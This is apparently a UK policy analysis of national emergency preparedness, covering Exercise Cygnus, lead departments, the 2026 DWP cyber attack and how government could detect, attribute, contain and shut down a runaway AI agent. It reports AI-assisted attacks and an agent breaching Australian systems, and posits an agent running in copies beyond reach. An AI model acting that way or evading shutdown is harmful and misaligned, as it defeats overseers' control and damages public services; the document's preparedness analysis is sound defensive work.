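A lack of funding is an obvious reason this process might stop. Older guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) required lead departments to plan, train, hold exercises and keep an emergency facility equipped. They had to negotiate with the Treasury for any extra money, so a high risk score did not guarantee them more funding.

Officials now measure the gaps more thoroughly than they did before the pandemic. The National Capabilities Assessment covers central government, and the UK Government has also assessed local resilience forums in four rounds since September 2024. These rounds covered subjects such as flooding, excess deaths, telecoms and cyber attacks, and helped departments find mismatches between local and national plans. The national assessment is internal, so Parliament cannot easily compare the gaps with the money available to close them.

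### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the devolved administrations, the NHS and local forums took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. In the simulation, Jeremy Hunt refused to empty the country's intensive care beds.

The exercise report concluded that the UK's plans, policies and response capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Organisations had written their own plans, but nobody had a clear view of how the plans would work together. Participants also doubted that social care could take all the patients that hospitals would need to discharge.

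The report listed 22 lessons. In 2017 the government set up a board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the health department, to act on them. But officials then moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet for about a year from November 2018. Hallett's inquiry heard that by June 2020 officials had finished acting on only eight of them.

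Yellowhammer understandably came first, because a no-deal exit had a date, unlike a pandemic. When the same few people prepare for every emergency, they will usually prioritise the one with a deadline. The board's work was still partly useful, since officials later reused the emergency legislation they had drafted for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

Even if officials had implemented all 22 lessons from Cygnus, the country would still have lacked a way to stop the virus from spreading. Cygnus tested the influenza plan, so its lessons were mainly about coping with large numbers of sick and dying people. A smaller exercise in February 2016, based on an outbreak of MERS, had pointed to the need for quarantine plans and a system for collecting data from patients' contacts, but the government had not prepared to do either on a national scale.

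### Audit and spending

The House of Lords committee found a gap between the people who analysed risks and those who would have to respond to them. The independent audit it wanted could have helped close that gap. In 2018, for example, an auditor could have asked which lessons from Cygnus were overdue, who was responsible for each, and how much it would cost to implement them.

Spending is a harder problem, because a government gets little credit for a disaster that does not happen. If new pumps keep a town dry, voters see the cost of the pumps but not the damage they prevented. Sir Oliver Letwin had this difficulty in mind when he told the committee that a resilience minister could not make the chancellor spend more. An audit can't remove this problem, but ministers who left a gap open would at least know they were doing so.

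Five years later, a different House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, looked at the problem again. Its report *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks for resilience, most of them unconnected. The committee wanted leaders and systems that would link strategy to operational capacity. It judged that current plans mostly dealt with single emergencies and that the government appeared complacent.

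The new committee also argued that preventing an emergency costs less than dealing with one. This is often true, but it depends on the cost of the measure and the likelihood of the emergency, so departments cannot use the argument alone to decide how much to spend. The committee's proposal for regular stress tests across several sectors is more useful, because ministers would learn from the results which gaps matter most.

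### The dispute over lead departments

The Home Secretary announced the lead departments for different kinds of emergency in July 2002. Cabinet Office guidance at the time generally gave the lead to the department that oversaw the affected sector day to day. This works well for a flood, but a pandemic fills hospitals, closes schools, disrupts trade and empties the streets, and the health secretary cannot make the education department plan for school closures.

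Hallett therefore recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies, which affect most of government and society at once. She wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for these emergencies, check the work of other departments and take unresolved problems to ministers. Departments would still have led on smaller emergencies.

The government accepted part of this. Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* that officials updated the government's crisis handbook in spring 2025, for the first time in more than a decade. The new edition gives the Cabinet Office a larger role in coordinating the response to whole-system crises. *The Little Amber Book*, the Cabinet Office's summary of the handbook, presents this change as a lesson from recent crises, including Covid-19.

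But the government kept the lead department model. In its July 2026 progress report, it argued that the model provides clear accountability and leaves the response to those with the most relevant expertise, relationships and powers. On 26 November officials withdrew the old guidance for lead departments and published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), a 79-page document that departments can use to assess themselves. It also covers how other departments should support the lead department, and the Cabinet Office's leadership role in catastrophic emergencies that affect the whole system.

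The compromise works better for responding to an emergency than for preparing for one. Cabinet Office officials can take charge once a pandemic has begun, but the health department will have spent the previous years writing the scenario and the plan. If the plan neglects schools, the Cabinet Office will have to deal with that gap during the pandemic. The independent panels that will examine plans for whole-system emergencies could help close such gaps earlier, provided departments have to act on the panels' findings.

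The government also has a reasonable argument against Hallett's proposal. Cabinet Office staff know much less about disease than health officials do, so they would need to recruit experts or depend on the department they had replaced. The National Resilience Committee suggested instead a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official. That would provide somebody to chase unfinished work, though Letwin's doubts about the minister's influence would still apply.

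The dispute is more awkward for AI because several departments would have a claim to lead. If a runaway AI agent disrupted payments and hospital bookings, the Treasury and the health department would oversee the affected sectors, while the AI minister's officials would know most about the cause. The Cabinet Office's page on UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery (2011) still offers a list of lead departments from August 2023. Officials wrote the list to accompany that year's register, which had no acute entry for AI.

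When no department is the obvious lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which one to choose. Taking a few hours to decide would matter little in a drought, but in a fast-moving cyber emergency, companies and hospitals might get conflicting instructions from different departments during that time.

### Preparing for consequences instead of causes

The main way to deal with risks that nobody has foreseen is to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital with a working generator can keep running during a power failure, whether the cause is a storm, a saboteur or a software fault. Its managers do not need to have thought of all three causes or to know which is most likely.

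The 2021 Lords committee used the term "generalised resilience" for the broader ability to withstand unforeseen shocks. This includes spare stocks, backup systems, trained volunteers, good communications and organisations that are used to working together. This approach avoids many of the problems with scenarios and scores, because a wrong forecast does less harm when preparations suit several possible futures.

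Generalised resilience still requires choices about money, because spare capacity is expensive and a generator is no use against a disease. Planners need scenarios to decide how long backup systems should last and how many people they should serve. Generalised resilience is therefore best at covering the uncertainty around known consequences, such as a loss of power, and weaker when an emergency requires something nobody has built. Covid-19 was such an emergency because it required mass testing, which ordinary crisis preparations did not include.

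For AI misuse, the approach works quite well. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Attackers had connected AI models to conventional hacking tools so that the models could plan each step, check the result and try again. But they exploited known weaknesses, and the AI tools mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations can therefore reduce the danger by fixing old flaws and keeping backups, which they should be doing anyway.

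### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions tested these preparations in practice. The department took its online services offline on 26 November but kept making payments. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that it brought in 600 extra staff to answer its helplines. The department also promised not to penalise people who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack.

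The prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited a well-rehearsed plan when he gave evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. The department had protected what mattered most to claimants without first having to find out who was responsible. Recovery was slower. Martin (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, that the online services were still down and the government had given no date for their return.

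Burnham ordered an expert-led review of the attack and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across all departments. After Cygnus, the difficulty was in acting on the recorded lessons, so the value of both reviews will depend on whether departments complete the work they recommend.

AI's role in the attack is less clear. In a single answer to the committee, Burnham first said that the evidence pointed to AI tools, then said that the government was confirming it. His office used the more cautious wording that day. Martin noted that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. Investigators had not yet identified who was responsible, according to the Associated Press (2026).

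The department could keep paying pensions without answering this question, but the government would need an answer to stop the attacker. If people were using AI as a tool, the police and intelligence agencies could try to find them. If an agent were acting without direction, officials would have to contact its developer, look for other copies and get them all switched off.

### What the UK could do about a runaway AI system

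Loss of control of an AI system adds four tasks to the usual work of restoring services: detecting the system, establishing what it is and who runs it, containing it, and shutting it down. The table lists the means available for each task in early December 2026.

| Task | Who could act | Means available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre, AI companies, victims | Model tests, network monitoring, reports from victims | AI companies have no general duty to report incidents |
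| Attribute | The National Cyber Security Centre, police, AI companies | Technical evidence and company records | The best evidence may be in the company's own records |
| Contain | Victims, cloud providers, ministers | Disconnecting affected systems; emergency regulations | Disconnecting a victim leaves the agent running elsewhere |
| Shut down | The developer or the cloud provider | Voluntary action; possibly emergency regulations | Limited reach over servers and companies abroad |
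| Restore services | Departments, operators, local forums | Existing plans for cyber attacks and lost services | Some services may have no manual alternative |

The last row is by far the strongest, because generalised resilience covers it. An agent could also weaken these preparations. For example, a hospital's backup booking system may fail at the same time as its main one if both depend on the same AI model.

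The government's broadest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make emergency regulations if a sufficiently serious emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. According to the Cabinet Office's crisis handbook, *The Amber Book*, these regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The lead department must draft them, working closely with the Cabinet Office.

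In principle, ministers might use such regulations to make a British data centre disconnect an AI system. The government did not use these powers even for Covid-19, so it has little experience of them. It would also have to decide who leads before anyone was clearly responsible for drafting the regulations. Officials could save time by writing a draft now, much as they reused pandemic legislation drafted from 2017 onwards. The government is reviewing the Act and plans to report in March 2027. The review is a good opportunity to examine whether the powers would work in an AI emergency.

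No British law could reach every copy of an AI system. The UK would need help from the developer, the cloud provider or a foreign government to deal with a copy running in another country. Agreeing on contacts and procedures beforehand would be much easier than finding the right person at an overseas company during an emergency.

Staffing is another limit. The National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. If each of those 80 occupied a specialist team for two weeks, about three teams would be busy at any time. Three times as many such attacks would require about nine teams on average, and more when several attacks happened at once.

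The government hopes that AI can take on some of this work. In the Budget it allocated £154 million to cyber defence, including £60 million for Cyber Shield, which the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as a programme to build AI agents for detecting, analysing and responding to attacks. Faster detection would help because an attack can spread before a person reads the first alert. But the government will have to decide what these agents may do without permission, because an agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital could itself cause an emergency.

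None of this has had a public test comparable to Cygnus. The national exercises in the July 2026 progress report concern a pandemic and home defence. The first, Exercise PEGASUS, involved departments, devolved governments, local forums, businesses and charities over three main days. Officials used its early findings in a pandemic strategy published in March 2026, which runs to 2030. That is a faster start than after Cygnus, but it is too early to judge whether the strategy will be carried out. The second, Albiston Shadow, is the hybrid-attack exercise planned for 2027. Officials could add an AI agent with no human controller to that scenario.

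### The measures of October to December 2026

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was likely, if not inevitable, that attackers would breach Britain's cyber defences, as an OpenAI agent had done in Australia. He announced several measures, including the extension of two pilot schemes that had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in the government's own systems. Eastern Eye reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead the cyber defence programme across departments.

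Narayan also promised preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to the news agency WAM (2026). Officials would examine how organisations could identify and report near misses, and whether the law needed strengthening. These promises come closest to filling the gaps in the UK's ability to respond, but they were the least specific.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, made this criticism at the time. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes the institute's UK policy lead, Nuala Polo, who said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that any duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to AI companies.

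By early December the government had made firmer commitments, but mostly on ordinary cyber security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords in October and had still not become law. It would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to ITPro, organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher penalties.

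Officials originally meant to publish the National Cyber Action Plan, as a strategy, by the end of 2025. They postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and missed another date in mid-November. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, cited unnamed sources who expected it on 9 December.

The Cabinet Office's 3 December press release, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, promised the plan later that month and announced some of its contents. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would no longer be allowed to pay ransoms to hackers, and medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks. The government intends to put these rules into a separate National Security Bill, so they too will need Parliament's approval.

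These reporting duties fall on victims, much as Polo feared. They should give the government a better count of attacks, and they are easier to enforce than rules for companies abroad. But victims can report only the attacks they notice. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI knew about the breach before the Australian government did, so a duty on the victim alone would not have led to an earlier report.

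In his evidence on 30 November, Burnham did call on AI developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. He presented this as one of four principles for an international agreement, along with human control, independent checks and protection against misuse. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. The Associated Press contrasts his position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Since many leading developers are American, the agreement could be weak or fail, and even a strong one is almost a year away.

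The new Cabinet committee on AI partly answers Letwin's objection, because Burnham will chair it and a prime minister can find money more easily than an AI minister can. But a committee cannot run an emergency response around the clock, and it will need a department to prepare the plans it approves.

### Proposals for AI emergencies

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Escalation means getting a warning from the people who first notice a problem to those with the authority to act. The UK has invested most in detection, through AISI, whose annual budget is about eight times the $10 million that its American equivalent receives. The UK has published much less on the other two.

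The Centre for Long-Term Resilience addressed an earlier stage in *AI incident reporting* (2024). It proposed that the government record failures in its own use of AI, work with regulators to find gaps in reporting, and build a central team to monitor and investigate incidents. These steps would provide evidence from small failures long before an emergency, and the government could start with its own systems without a new law. But a reporting system cannot stop a runaway agent, so the two proposals work best together.

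Neither is of much use if the company with the evidence refuses to cooperate. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This would give ministers some influence over a foreign developer that wants British customers, but it would not affect a developer with no British customers or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A strict rule could also lead companies to delay releasing products in the UK, including those that defenders need.

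Australia has taken a more practical first step. The *Terms of Reference* from the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) set up a rapid review of the government's arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. Burnham's review of departmental defences is narrower because it covers only whether attackers can get in. A British version of the Australian review would also cover who takes charge once an AI system is inside, and which decisions they can make without waiting for legal advice.

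An exercise would be the quickest way to find out whether the government can act. It could begin late on a Friday with the same unexplained intrusion at three hospitals and a bank. A day later, an AI company would identify the intruder as its own AI agent but find only some of the copies. Officials would have to appoint a lead department, decide what to tell the public and draft an order to a data centre, while the hospitals tried to work without their usual systems until Monday. Each weakness they found would need a named owner, a budget and a deadline, and Parliament would need a list of any still unresolved a year later.
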